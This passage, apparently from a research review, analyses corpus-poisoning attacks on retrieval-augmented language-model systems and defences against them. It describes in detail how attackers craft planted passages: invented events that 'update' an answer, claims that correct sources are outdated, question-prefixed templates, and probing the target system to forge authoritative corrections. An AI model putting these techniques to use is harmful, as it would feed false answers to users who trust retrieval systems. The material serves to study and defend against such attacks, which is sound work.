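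The single-attempt version of ADMIT averages 55%, even though its generator has read the opposing evidence and the stand-in's reasons. PoisonedRAG, whose attacker sees no opposing evidence, averages 57% against the same reader. The comparison is slightly unfair to ADMIT, because the PoisonedRAG attacker had up to 50 attempts at an easier test. Still, it suggests that knowing the opposing evidence helps little by itself, and that most of the benefit comes from testing drafts against that evidence and discarding the failures.

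In a separate run on FEVER with o1-mini as the reader, the researchers removed the proxy evidence and the stand-in checker together. The attack's success rate fell by about 32 points, while the retriever returned the attack passages about as often as before. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that fitting the passages to the evidence beside them matters, though it doesn't show how much each of the two parts contributes.

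In most of the cases the attack lost, the reader answered "not enough information". Falsehoods written without the opposing evidence could still keep the reader from the correct verdict, but they did not lead it to the false one. The researchers suspect that passages written independently may also contradict one another. If so, part of the 32 points comes from disagreement among the five false passages rather than a poorer fit with the true ones.

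If a close fit with the real evidence were decisive, better estimates of that evidence should produce better attacks, but the results are mixed. Proxy evidence that a language model wrote from memory did 11 points better than web snippets on FEVER but 17 points worse on HealthVer. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model already knows the general facts in FEVER well. Adding snippets did not reliably help, and attack success on FEVER and Climate-FEVER fell as the number rose from one to five. These tests vary the source and amount of proxy evidence, so they only indirectly vary how closely it resembles the passages that the victim system retrieves.

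How sure the reader was beforehand made a large difference. Wu and colleagues sorted a separate sample of FEVER claims by the verdicts GPT-4o gave before the attack, first from memory and then with clean passages:

| GPT-4o's verdicts before the attack | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Both correct | 52% |
| One "supported", the other "refuted" | 75% |
| Both "not enough information" | 98% |

In the bottom row, the attacker had little evidence to fit or overcome. The top row is a better guide to how often a tailored passage defeats evidence that the reader had used correctly. The attacker needed five of the ten passages to reach the 52% in that row.

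In every successful attack, the justification stated the target verdict, but it did not always support that verdict. In one FEVER case, o1-mini returned "refuted" with an explanation that was consistent with the clean evidence and rejected the planted passage.

### An invented event that changes the answer

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PURPOSE*, instead leave the clean evidence in place. They target systems with a conflict-resolution step, which compares disagreeing evidence before the system answers. They reason that because this step exists to catch contradictions, the attacker should avoid creating any.

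The PURPOSE attacker has one passage per question and asks a publicly available language model for related facts rather than searching the web. These "proxy facts" estimate both the content of the clean passages and what the reader model learned in training. The same language model chooses a wrong answer that is plausible given the facts, lists authorities on the subject, and composes a "pivot event" with a story around it. It then rewrites the story so that the target answer appears in the first and last sentences. The question goes at the front of the passage, as in PoisonedRAG. Unlike the ADMIT attacker, the PURPOSE attacker never tests a draft.

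In the paper's example, the question is who Apple's chief executive is. The attacker falsely claims that Tim Cook recently stepped down and that the board appointed the target person. Everything the reader knows about Cook's time in charge can still be true.

Wang and colleagues state three conditions for the event. Write $F$ for the proxy facts, $e$ for the event, $A^{*}$ for the correct answer and $R$ for the target answer. The symbol $\models$ means "implies" and $\bot$ means a contradiction:

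$$F\cup\{e\}\not\models\bot, \qquad F\cup\{e\}\models R, \qquad e\models\neg A^{*}$$

The event must not contradict the facts. It must imply the target answer when combined with them, and rule out the correct answer on its own.

Read literally, the conditions cannot all hold when the facts include the correct answer, as they usually will. If $F\models A^{*}$ and $e\models\neg A^{*}$, then $F\cup\{e\}$ implies both $A^{*}$ and $\neg A^{*}$, a contradiction that the first condition rules out.

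Adding dates removes the problem. Let $A^{*}(t)$ mean that $A^{*}$ is the correct answer at time $t$. The facts establish $A^{*}(t_0)$, and the event rules out $A^{*}(t_1)$ for a later time $t_1$. Cook can have been chief executive last year but not now. Wang and colleagues clearly intend this reading, since they describe the event as a recent development that builds on the older record.

### Answers that cannot change

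The dated version works only if the answer can differ between $t_0$ and $t_1$. Later events cannot change who played Willoughby in a 1995 film, so an event that rules out Greg Wise now also rules him out at the earlier date.

The attacker can get around this by writing about the records instead of the film. For example, a document can say that old cast lists credited Wise and newer ones credit Grant. Both statements can be true, but they imply that Grant played the part only if the newer lists are right, in which case the older ones were wrong. The example from Lu and colleagues about rediscovered studio contracts works this way. It reads like an update but still denies the earlier claim about the film.

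A case study by Wang and colleagues has the same difficulty. The question is who has won the most NBA "most valuable player" awards. The correct answer is Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six, and Michael Jordan has five. The attacker invents a 2024 revision of the league's records that transfers Abdul-Jabbar's 1977 award to Jordan. This would give Abdul-Jabbar five awards and Jordan six, so both original totals would be false unless they describe the record before 2024. Wang and colleagues argue, however, that the revision denies neither total. One of the systems under attack reported no conflict and answered "Michael Jordan".

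Wang and colleagues also examined whether the attack depends on answers that change. A language model sorted the questions into three types, and the researchers checked its labels by hand. The table shows PURPOSE's success rate against a plain system, averaged over five readers, with PoisonedRAG's in brackets. These rates include replies that present both answers as plausible.

| Type of question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
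|---|---|---|---|
| The answer changes over time | 84% (66%) | 88% (76%) | 79% (37%) |
| A settled fact that new evidence could revise | 63% (48%) | 90% (66%) | 50% (30%) |
| A fact fixed by definition or scope | 79% (58%) | 87% (45%) | 49% (39%) |

The results on MS MARCO match the predicted pattern. PURPOSE does about 30 points worse on fixed facts, whose answers cannot change, than on changing ones, while PoisonedRAG, whose documents do not describe a change, does about equally well on both. The other two question sets do not fit this pattern. PURPOSE succeeds on 79% and 87% of their fixed facts, although no event could satisfy all three conditions when the proxy facts already contain the fixed fact.

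Logical consistency therefore cannot be what makes the attack work on those questions. The readers seem to accept a claim that a fact has changed without checking whether it could have, as GPT-5.5 appeared to do with CorruptRAG. Each group has only 18 to 54 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

### How much the fitting contributes

Wang and colleagues tested whether PURPOSE reduces conflict by having DeepSeek-V3.2 score the passages from four attacks. The conflict score measures disagreement with the proxy facts, where 0 means none, 1 means the passage explains the change adequately, 2 means it explains the change inadequately, and 3 means it directly contradicts the facts. The support score, from 0 to 1, measures how clearly the passage backs the target answer.

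One of the other attacks, PARADOX, gives its attacker an extra advantage, because that attacker can read the documents the target system retrieves. The attacker then describes the correct answer as outdated. The table gives averages over the three question sets, and over five readers for the success rates:

| Attack | Conflict | Support | Success against a plain system |
|---|---|---|---|
| PURPOSE | 1.18 | 0.99 | 76% |
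| PARADOX | 2.71 | 1.00 | 71% |
| PoisonedRAG | 2.71 | 0.88 | 50% |
| AuthChain | 2.11 | 0.74 | 49% |

PURPOSE has by far the lowest conflict score, but a score near 1 still means that its passages disagree with the facts and explain why. The scoring also favours PURPOSE, because the attacker wrote its passages to fit these same facts, and DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied the facts, wrote the passages and gave the scores.

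PARADOX is harder to explain on the fitting view, because it conflicts with the facts as much as PoisonedRAG does and still comes within 5 points of PURPOSE. The two attacks with nearly full support for the target answer score far higher than the other two, whatever their conflict scores. In a plain system, clear support for the false answer therefore seems to matter more than agreement with the true facts. But PURPOSE's lead over PARADOX grows to about 10 points when the system has a conflict-resolution step, where low conflict should help most.

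Wang and colleagues also built the attack up in five steps. They used 100 Natural Questions items and DeepSeek-V3.2 as both writer and reader. Success here means that the reply gave only the target answer:

| Version of the passage | Plain system | Average of three systems with conflict resolution |
|---|---|---|
| States the target answer | 64% | 37% |
| Adds an invented event | 66% | 40% |
| Fits the event to the proxy facts | 65% | 42% |
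| Aligns the passage with the question and cites unnamed authorities | 80% | 55% |
| Names the authorities | 82% | 59% |

The view depends on the step that fits the event to the facts, but by this measure that step made almost no difference. If replies that accept both answers also count, it added about 5 points across the four systems, mostly in one system, which began to hedge more often. The largest gain came from the fourth version, in which the model reworked the passage around the question and repeated the target answer.

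Wang and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the combination of a compatible event and an aligned passage. They may be right, since alignment might work only when the event already fits the facts. Testing this would require an aligned passage with an event chosen without regard to the facts, and none of the five versions includes one.

Naming the authorities added only 2 to 4 points. The fourth version already referred to unnamed authorities, so this figure doesn't measure the full effect of appealing to authority.

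Giving the proxy facts to AuthChain made that attack less effective. Its success rate against the plain system fell from 42% to 26%, and the share of replies that accepted the correct answer rose from 49% to 67%. Its success rate also fell against the other three systems.

A likely reason is that the proxy facts tend to contain the correct answer, and nothing in an AuthChain passage explains why that answer no longer holds. True context seems to help the attacker only when it comes with a reason to draw a different conclusion. The ablation in *DenialRAG* also suggests this, since naming the correct answer raised the attack's success when the passage also rejected that answer.

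PURPOSE's average success on Natural Questions also ranged from 52% to 71% depending on which model the attacker used. Wang and colleagues link this to how informative the model's proxy facts are. But the same model also chose the target answer and wrote the passage, and in earlier results with PoisonedRAG, using a better model to write the passage could add about 20 points on its own.

### Denying the correct answer or conceding it

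These strategies can differ by only a few words. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the *Chicago Fire* example from *DenialRAG*. The DenialRAG attacker rejects the correct count of 23 episodes, whereas the attacker in the newer method, MONOLOGUE, concedes that 23 is the established figure and then introduces a dated production record that gives 24. Because a finished season cannot gain an episode, the MONOLOGUE passage also implies that 23 was wrong, but it does not state this.

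MONOLOGUE also goes further in estimating the evidence, because its attacker questions the system under attack. The attacker asks the target question and then five follow-ups to find out which records the system treats as reliable, what gaps it acknowledges, and whether it would accept the target answer if an authoritative update supported it. The attacker then invents a correction and attributes it to the kind of source the system described as reliable. The attacker tests drafts on a stand-in reader, but shows it only the false passage, as in PoisonedRAG.

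Zhao and colleagues compared the attacks with Llama 3.1 8B as the reader, one poisoned passage and *k* = 5:

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONOLOGUE | 82% | 82% | 40% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 65% | 49% | 60% |
| AuthChain | 58% | 63% | 33% |

Conceding the old answer worked better on two question sets but 20 points worse on the third. One advantage of these results over PURPOSE's is that Zhao and colleagues took their questions and wrong answers from a standard set. Lu and colleagues recommend this because some wrong answers are easier to make convincing than others.

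Wang and colleagues let each attack use its own wrong answer, and the choice of answer can matter a great deal. One question in their study is where the mitochondria are in a sperm cell. The correct answer is the midpiece, and the target answer was "head and midpiece", which a reader could adopt without giving up the correct answer.

An appendix to *PURPOSE* compares the attack directly with CorruptRAG-AK, which Wang and colleagues rebuilt with help from Korn's public version. Against plain systems running GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5-Plus, CorruptRAG-AK scored higher in eight of the nine combinations of reader and question set, averaging 80% to PURPOSE's 71%. On GPT-5.2 it scored 20 points higher. In systems with a conflict-resolution step, PURPOSE scored higher in most of the comparisons.

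The CorruptRAG template by Zhang and colleagues appeals to the latest data, so it is partly an update story itself, though without the invented event or the supporting facts. Its success therefore doesn't show that denial works better than accommodation. In a plain system, a bare claim that the answer has changed does at least as well as a detailed account of how it changed. The added detail seems to help mainly when something in the system checks the claim.

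*DenialRAG* offers some indirect evidence that outright denial works less well on stronger models. Between four cheaper models and four frontier ones, DenialRAG's average success fell from 84% to 53%, while CorruptRAG-AK's fell only from 77% to 65%. This fits the paper's view that updates are harder to check than denials. But PoisonedRAG, which contains no update story, had an equally small drop, from 55% to 43%, so CorruptRAG-AK's small drop is weak evidence that its update story protects it.

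The papers on PURPOSE and DenialRAG do not compare the two attacks. The existing results suggest that attacks benefit from giving the reader some reason to set the correct answer aside. They do not show that conceding the answer works better than denying it, or that the surrounding facts have to match the clean evidence.

Extending the test proposed earlier, which compares "outdated" with "wrong from the start" on facts that can and cannot change, could settle the question. Researchers would put the poisoned passage directly into the prompt beside the same clean passages, so that retrieval could not affect the result. They would split "outdated" into two stories, one in which the answer was true until a recent event and one in which someone has corrected an old record. They would also vary the supporting details, drawing them from the clean passages, a model's memory, or unrelated facts of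 the same length.

Korn's comparison of system designs is a good model for the controls. Korn used the same reader and questions throughout and removed 229 questions whose supposedly wrong answer was also correct. The sample would need to be larger than usual, since a success rate of 70% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 9 points.

If compatibility matters, a document saying the correct answer was true until recently should work better than one saying it was wrong from the start, but only on questions whose answers can change. If it matters how closely the document fits the clean passages, details taken from those passages should work better than details from memory, and both should work better than unrelated facts. If the source of the details makes no difference and every stated reason works about equally well, accommodation would be a milder way of discrediting the correct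 answer, not a separate explanation of why these attacks succeed.

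## How much of the advantage is retrieval and how much is wording

Most comparisons so far are between optimised attacks, so they cannot show what optimisation adds to a plain falsehood. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* points out that what happens at retrieval is hard to isolate when the planted content, the attacker's knowledge of the question and the number of planted passages all change together. Korn changed only the text, running a naive passage and an optimised one on the same questions with the same wrong answer, and estimated how much of the difference came from retrieval and how much from the text itself.

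### One wrong answer, two passages

Korn began with the 3,452 test questions of Natural Questions and a corpus of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, each about 100 words long. A question stayed in the study only if the retriever's top ten already included a passage marked as containing the answer, and only if the attacker's target answer was actually wrong. That left 921 questions. Because of the first filter, the reader nearly always received correct evidence, so an attack had to outweigh that evidence to succeed.

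For each question, GPT-5.2 chose one wrong answer and wrote two passages supporting it. The naive passage is the 80-to-120-word paragraph described earlier. GPT-5.2 wrote it to match clean passages on the subject, so it may be easier to retrieve than an ordinary mistake. The optimised passage, CorruptRAG-AK, is the question followed by about 30 words dismissing the correct answer as outdated. Korn skipped the step in which Zhang and colleagues first try the text on a test model. In each run, the corpus contained one planted passage per question.

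GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, was the reader in four system designs. The plain design gave it the top ten passages in a single prompt. In the agent design, it wrote its own searches, each returning ten passages, and decided when it had enough to answer. In the debate design, a separate copy of the model read each of the ten passages, the copies received one another's answers over several rounds, and another copy wrote the final answer.

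For the recursive design, Korn took the top 100 results and supplied every passage from the Wikipedia articles they came from, typically about 2,600 passages rather than a short list. The model writes code to search and compare parts of this text and calls itself on smaller pieces.

### Success once the passage is retrieved

The retriever returned the optimised passage for nearly every question. It returned the naive passage for about 61.5% of questions in the three designs that use a top-ten search. In the recursive design, the supplied text contained the naive passage for 94.5% of questions.

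The next table gives success rates only for questions where the planted passage reached the system and the system had answered correctly without it:

| Design | Correct answers without poison | Naive passage | Optimised passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |

In the plain design, the naive passage succeeded about half the time and the optimised one more than four-fifths of the time. Most naive passages failed against the agent, and optimised ones succeeded almost three times as often. The optimised passage also did better in the recursive design, by a smaller margin that still exceeds the statistical uncertainty. In the debate design, the two did equally well.

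### Splitting the difference

The two success columns do not cover quite the same questions, because the naive column leaves out those where the retriever missed the naive passage. To correct for this, Korn compared the attacks on the set $\mathcal{Q}_{\cap}$ of questions for which both passages reached the system:

$$\text{wording effect} = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{optimised}}(\mathcal{Q}_{\cap}) - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{naive}}(\mathcal{Q}_{\cap})$$

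The retrieval effect is whatever remains of the overall difference:

$$\text{retrieval effect} = \big(\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{optimised}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{naive}}\big) - \text{wording effect}$$

Here Korn used all 921 questions, including those the system got wrong without poison. The results, in percentage points, were:

| Design | Total difference | Wording | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50.2 | 32.2 | 18.0 |
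| Agent | 34.5 | 30.2 | 4.3 |
| Recursive | 8.4 | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| Debate | 17.7 | −1.8 | 19.5 |

The results change little when only questions that each design had answered correctly without poison are counted. For the plain design, wording then accounts for 33.8 points of the advantage and retrieval for 17.4.

By this measure, wording contributes more than retrieval in every design except debate. But the formula depends on an assumption, which is easier to see when the plain design's questions are split by whether the retriever returned the naive passage. The numbers below are approximate because I calculated them from Korn's published rates as if the retriever returned exactly 61.5% of the naive passages and all of the optimised ones.

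| Questions | Number | Naive attack succeeded | Optimised attack succeeded | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive passage retrieved | 566 | 295 (52%) | 477 (84%) | 182 |
| Naive passage not retrieved | 355 | 7 (2%) | 287 (81%) | 280 |
| All | 921 | 302 (33%) | 764 (83%) | 462 |

The 182 extra successes in the top row come from the wording, since both passages reached the reader. The 280 in the second row could come from retrieval or wording. The naive passage failed there because the reader never saw it, and nobody knows how often it would have succeeded if the reader had.

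Korn's formula assumes that the optimised text would have kept the same 32-point lead on the questions where the retriever missed the naive passage. The naive passage would then have succeeded on about 49% of them, which would attribute about 165 of the 280 extra successes to retrieval and the rest to wording. The assumption is reasonable because the optimised passage did nearly as well on these questions (81%) as on the others (84%), so they do not seem unusually easy or hard to attack. Even if the assumption is somewhat off, wording remains the larger part unless the naive passage would have succeeded on more than about 67% of these questions.

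Some successes need both improvements, and in Korn's split these count towards wording. Under the same assumption, improving only the naive passage's retrieval would add 18 points, while improving only its text, with the passage still reaching the reader 61.5% of the time, would add about 20. The remaining 12 points appear only when the attacker does both. In a plain system, then, either improvement alone adds about the same amount.

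The optimised passage had the same large lead in retrieval with the agent, but the retrieval effect was only 4.3 points because the agent accepted a retrieved naive passage just 17% of the time. Retrieving the naive passage more often would therefore have gained the attacker little.

The weighting rule introduced with the discrediting view gives another way to read the top row. In that rule, $w$ is the weight the reader gives each correct passage relative to the planted one. The reader had almost the same correct evidence under both attacks, so the difference in success reflects a change in $w$. The rise from 52% to 84% implies that the optimised text cut $w$ to about a fifth of its value under the naive text. This figure is rough because the rule ignores the reader's memory and treats all questions alike.

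These results come from one small reader, one question set and one run of each condition. The optimised attack also works on other readers. In tests by Wang and colleagues on Natural Questions, it succeeded 91% of the time in a plain system with GPT-5.2, 87% with Llama 3.3 70B and 69% with Qwen3.5-Plus. They did not test Korn's naive passage for comparison, so their results do not show whether retrieval and wording contribute in similar proportions for those models.

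### Rank and success

According to *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, the first studies of RAG poisoning led researchers to treat a passage's rank and similarity score as early signs of whether an attack would succeed. Korn did not control for rank, and the optimised passage probably ranked higher than the naive one because it begins with the question. In all three of Korn's printed debate examples, the first of the ten copies has the planted passage, which is consistent with that passage ranking first. Some of the wording effect could therefore come from position.

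Other studies suggest that position explains little of it. In *DenialRAG*, moving the false passage among five positions made no consistent difference. Comparisons between attacks point the same way:

- Wu and colleagues found large differences in success between ADMIT, PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG, although the retriever returned practically all the passages from each.
- In the tests by Wang and colleagues on Natural Questions, retrieved PoisonedRAG passages had a better average rank than retrieved PURPOSE passages (1.11 against 1.43) but produced the wrong answer in a plain system only 51% of the time, against 86%.
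- Lu and colleagues measured the highest success on Natural Questions for ToxicRAG, the attack for which a planted passage came first least often.

Rank may still matter for any one attack. Lu and colleagues also tested ToxicRAG with four retrievers. On Natural Questions, two of them put a planted passage first for 73% and 65% of questions, and the attack's success rate was 79% with both. The other two did so for about 40% of questions, and the success rates were 71% and 68%. With 100 questions and a single run, these differences could be chance, but they are in the expected direction.

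### What the wording effect includes

Korn's wording effect covers every difference between the two texts. The optimised passage claims that other sources are outdated, but it also opens with the question, is less than half as long as the naive paragraph, and states the wrong answer outright, whereas the naive paragraph surrounds it with detail.

The copied question is the most troublesome of these differences because it can help with both retrieval and persuasion. When Zhang and colleagues moved the question to the end of their template passage, success fell by 19 points but retrieval hardly dropped. A good part of Korn's 32 points could come from the same effect.

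Two other results suggest that the rest of the text matters as well. A PoisonedRAG passage resembles a naive passage with the question attached, and CorruptRAG-AK beat it by 30 points in the *DenialRAG* results for GPT-5-mini. That difference is close to Korn's, although the *DenialRAG* experiment used string matching, three question sets and five retrieved passages. Wang and colleagues built up the PURPOSE passage in steps, with the question at the front of every version, and the full passage beat a bare statement of the wrong answer by 18 points in the plain system.

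Adding two passages to Korn's design would show how much of this attack's advantage comes from retrieval and how much from wording: the naive paragraph with the question in front, and the optimised text without the question.

In the agent and recursive designs, part of the apparent wording effect may come from retrieval. Korn counts a passage as retrieved by the agent if the agent's first search returns it. But the agent can search again in different words, and a passage that begins with the question probably turns up in more of those later searches than the naive passage. For the recursive design, Korn counts any passage in the supplied text as retrieved, whether or not the model's code reads it. If the code searches for words from the question, it is more likely to find a passage that repeats the question.

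### Careful comparison or dilution

Korn acknowledges that the recursive design's low success rates have two possible causes. The model may compare evidence more carefully, or the planted passage may have little influence because it is one among about 2,600. Korn argues that dilution cannot fully explain the low rates, because the naive passage reached the recursive system more often than it reached the others and still usually failed. This argument is weak, because a false passage can reach the system and still be diluted by the much larger collection around it.

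The agent's results are a better reason to doubt that dilution explains everything. The agent read only ten passages per search, yet it resisted naive passages as well as the recursive design did. Against the optimised passage, it failed nearly twice as often as the recursive design, which the extra clean evidence may have protected. Giving a simpler system the same text would test this, but about 90% of these collections exceed the 128,000 tokens that Korn gives as GPT-5-mini's limit, so the test would need a different model or smaller collections. The recursive design is also slow, taking a median of 79.5 seconds per question, compared with 11.0 for the agent and 6.4 for the plain design.

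The agent's resistance may also depend on the attacker having only one passage. Wu and colleagues planted five passages per claim to attack a fact-checking agent that wrote its own search queries, and succeeded on 88% to 94% of claims. Their attack and task differed from Korn's, so the results are not directly comparable.

### Wrong answers and hedged answers

Korn had GPT-5-mini sort every answer into one of seven categories according to whether it was right, how certain it sounded, and whether it mentioned a problem with the sources. The published totals show that the attack success rate must include hedged answers, which offer both the correct and the wrong answer without choosing. The next table merges the categories and covers all 921 questions. Each cell gives the share under the naive attack, then under the optimised one:

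| Design | Correct | Both answers offered | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63.5% → 16.5% | 12.1% → 10.9% | 23.1% → 72.6% | 1.3% → 0.1% |
| Agent | 83.9% → 51.5% | 8.0% → 18.2% | 6.4% → 29.3% | 1.6% → 1.0% |
| Recursive | 77.5% → 69.1% | 6.0% → 1.5% | 16.3% → 29.2% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| Debate | 41.5% → 26.8% | 42.8% → 52.2% | 1.9% → 1.5% | 13.7% → 19.4% |

In the plain design, optimisation did not increase hedging, so the extra successes are outright wrong answers. Hedging does explain why the optimised attack succeeded more often against the agent than against the recursive design. Over all questions, its success rates were 45.9% and 27.0%, but the two designs gave wrong answers equally often. Some wrong answers were not the attacker's, and the recursive design made more mistakes of its own (6.8% without poison, compared with the agent's 2.3%). Similarly, when Dahal and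 Xiong compared defences, counting endorsements instead of mentions changed which defence looked best.

Nearly all successful attacks on the debate design produce hedged answers. Even without poison, this design did not give a single answer on 41.4% of questions, listing several possibilities on 29.6% and giving no answer on 11.7%. When one copy of the model reports the attacker's answer from its passage, the copy that writes the reply tends to list that answer beside the correct one.

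This offers a simple explanation for why wording showed no effect. A naive passage is enough to get the wrong answer onto the list, and more persuasive text cannot improve on that. Korn suggests instead that debate filters out persuasive language, which is possible but hard to confirm from a system that so rarely gives a single answer.

Korn warns that the reimplementation may understate how well debate can work, because it uses a different model from the original and passes the copies' full answers between rounds instead of summaries. But when Wang and colleagues ran the same debate method with five other readers, it answered only 36% to 74% of unpoisoned Natural Questions items correctly, so Korn's version is not the only one that does poorly on clean questions.

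The judge model is unreliable at identifying correct answers that also flag a problem with the sources. In a check of 384 answers against human labels, only 48.5% of those it put in this category belonged there. The raw rates under the optimised attack run from 7.5% for the plain design to 21.6% for debate, and Korn estimates that the true rates are about half as high. Debate's lead is also doubtful because the judge found such warnings in 17.0% of the debate design's answers when the corpus contained no poison. The attack raised that figure by only 4.6 points, compared with 10.9 for the agent. The judge's errors hardly affect the success rates, since most of the mislabelled answers were correct but contained no warning.

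### Answers that repeat the attack's reasoning

One of Korn's questions asks who has won the most Gold Gloves, a baseball fielding award, at shortstop. The correct answer is Ozzie Smith, and the attacker's answer is Omar Vizquel. The plain system answered Vizquel, saying that many sources list Smith but the latest data confirm Vizquel. The agent answered Smith and noted that one document incorrectly put Vizquel first. The recursive system gave Smith's name and total, and the debate system listed both players.

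The plain system's answer repeats both the attacker's claim and the reason given for it. To see how common this is, Korn searched the wrong answers under the optimised attack for the attack's main phrases, "outdated", "latest data" and "incorrectly". At least one appeared in 34% of the plain design's 668 wrong answers, 39% of the recursive design's 269 and 63% of the agent's 270. None appeared in the debate design's 14, which are too few to show much.

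This is some of the most direct evidence that readers take in the claim about outdated sources, as the discrediting view requires. It does not show that the claim caused the error, because Korn did not count the same phrases in correct answers, where they might also appear when a reader rejects the passage.

Korn suggests that the agent's repeated searches give it more chances to absorb the attacker's language. The form of the answers may matter as much, because the agent tends to describe its search, whereas the plain system sometimes replies with only a name and so can't repeat the attacker's phrases. The phrases could therefore influence the plain system more than the 34% figure reflects.

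### Which questions are vulnerable

The designs often failed on different questions. Under the optimised attack, all four designs adopted the attacker's answer on 119 questions, none did on 114, and some but not all did on the other 688. The plain design failed on 94.7% of the questions where at least one design failed.

The correct answers to the 119 questions had a median length of 15 characters and were typically names, dates or numbers. For the 114 questions that every design withstood, the median was 56 characters, and many answers had several parts. Korn suggests that it is easier to invent a plausible substitute for a short answer, such as the actor's name in the Willoughby question. The attack's 30-word limit may also matter, because it leaves little room to replace a long explanation.

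## Whether conflict-handling systems and stronger models resist

Of the four designs Korn compared, only the debate design was developed to settle disagreements between sources, and it often failed to give a single answer even without poisoned documents. Several other systems have the same purpose, and there are good arguments both for and against expecting them to remove the threat.

Conflict-handling systems might resist a one-passage attack by comparing the answers that different passages support. The attack succeeds when the reader model receives five or ten passages at once and accepts the one presented as settling the question. A system could instead group the passages by answer, then check each answer against what the model learned in training. It should find that one source names Hugh Grant as Willoughby, while several sources and the model's training support Greg Wise. A more capable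 model should make this comparison more reliably.

The sceptical argument is that developers designed these systems mainly for honest disagreement, which has causes such as outdated pages, irrelevant search results and people who share a name. An attacker can explain why the correct cast lists are wrong, which a page with an honest mistake about the cast would not do, and can add the detail and official sources that make a document look reliable.

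### Systems that compare passages with memory or with each other

*Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes AstuteRAG, a system that works in three steps. The model first writes down relevant information from memory, or nothing if it has no reliable information. It then sorts this text and the retrieved passages into groups that agree with each other, keeping track of which came from memory and which from the search. Finally, it proposes one answer for each group and picks the most reliable, based on where the information came from, how many passages agree and how thorough they are.

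In one printed example, the question is who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's own text and one retrieved passage wrongly name Zachary Levi. Four other retrieved passages name Jason Lee, and the system answers "Jason Lee".

Wang, Wan and colleagues tested AstuteRAG on about 1,000 questions, with ten Google results for each. For 19.2% of the questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave conflicting answers with and without the search results. The model's memory was right in 47.4% of these cases and the search results in 52.6%, so always trusting the same source would be right about half the time. AstuteRAG chose correctly about 80% of the time.

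The benefit can be much smaller, even on questions whose web sources conflict naturally. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (2026)* used 100 such questions, with GPT-4o mini as the reader. AstuteRAG answered 50% correctly, compared with 48% for a plain system.

*TrustRAG* (2025) filters the retrieved passages before making a similar comparison. It clusters them and removes suspicious ones, which should work better against several similar planted passages than against one. The model then writes a single text from memory, looks for information that the sources agree on, discards what seems malicious, and checks the retrieved passages against its own knowledge.

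FaithfulRAG aims for an answer that is faithful to the retrieved text, although it breaks the disagreement down into individual facts and uses the model's knowledge as a reference for checking that text. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) reports a score of 81.7% on FaithEval with a small Mistral model, 8.5 points above the best rival. FaithEval's passages contradict common sense, so a high score means the model follows the passage anyway, which is also what an attacker wants.

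The debate method that Korn reimplemented, MADAM-RAG, comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025). A separate copy of the model reads each passage, so when one of ten passages is planted, nine copies start from clean text.

### RobustRAG and its guarantee

RobustRAG also reads passages separately, but it combines the answers by counting rather than by debate. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the $k$ retrieved passages into groups of $\omega$ and has the model answer from each group alone. An attacker who has planted $k'$ passages can corrupt at most $k'$ of these answers, however persuasive the passages are.

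Multiple-choice questions show how this leads to a guarantee. Each group votes for an answer. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up, counted only from the clean passages that the attacker cannot push out of the results. With one passage in each group, the leading answer is certain to win if

$$v_1 - v_2 > k'$$

Suppose one of ten passages is planted. If five of the nine clean passages name Wise, one names Grant by mistake and three name neither, Wise leads by four votes. The planted passage can only reduce that lead to three. If only one clean passage names Wise and the other eight name neither, the planted passage produces a tie, and the guarantee fails.

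Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded in many ways. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each word at most once per group, and keeps the words that enough groups used. The model then writes the final answer from those words without seeing the passages. To certify a question, the researchers find the words that an attacker could cause to be kept or dropped, run the model on every possible combination of them, and take the worst result. The certificate covers attackers who know everything about the system.

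On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for a plain system. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the planted text contained. The other questions may still be hard to attack. In tests, RobustRAG cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG and prompt injection attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

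RobustRAG's guarantee is useful only if clean passages that help to answer the question outnumber the planted ones, as Xiang and colleagues state. Those passages must also be informative when the model reads them separately. If one page gives an actor's name and another connects the actor to the role, the model may be unable to answer from either page alone. Reading passages in larger groups reduces this problem, but one planted passage can then spoil a whole group's answer. If all the passages form a single group, RobustRAG becomes ordinary retrieval-augmented generation.

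The first condition often fails. About 70% of the Google results that Wang, Wan and colleagues collected did not contain the correct answer. At that rate, five retrieved passages would give a system only one or two useful votes on average.

### The same system with different readers

The PURPOSE attack, with its invented event that supposedly changes the answer, is a direct test of designed disagreement. Wang and colleagues ran it against three conflict-handling systems with five readers. The table shows how often the reply gave only the attacker's answer on Natural Questions, with accuracy on the unpoisoned corpus in brackets:

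| Reader | Plain system | AstuteRAG | FaithfulRAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% (74%) | 71% (90%) | 81% (76%) | 30% (74%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% (73%) | 58% (89%) | 80% (60%) | 39% (62%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% (67%) | 25% (89%) | 78% (70%) | 14% (48%) |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 58% (60%) | 15% (89%) | 78% (75%) | 18% (59%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 67% (77%) | 9% (89%) | 75% (66%) | 11% (36%) |

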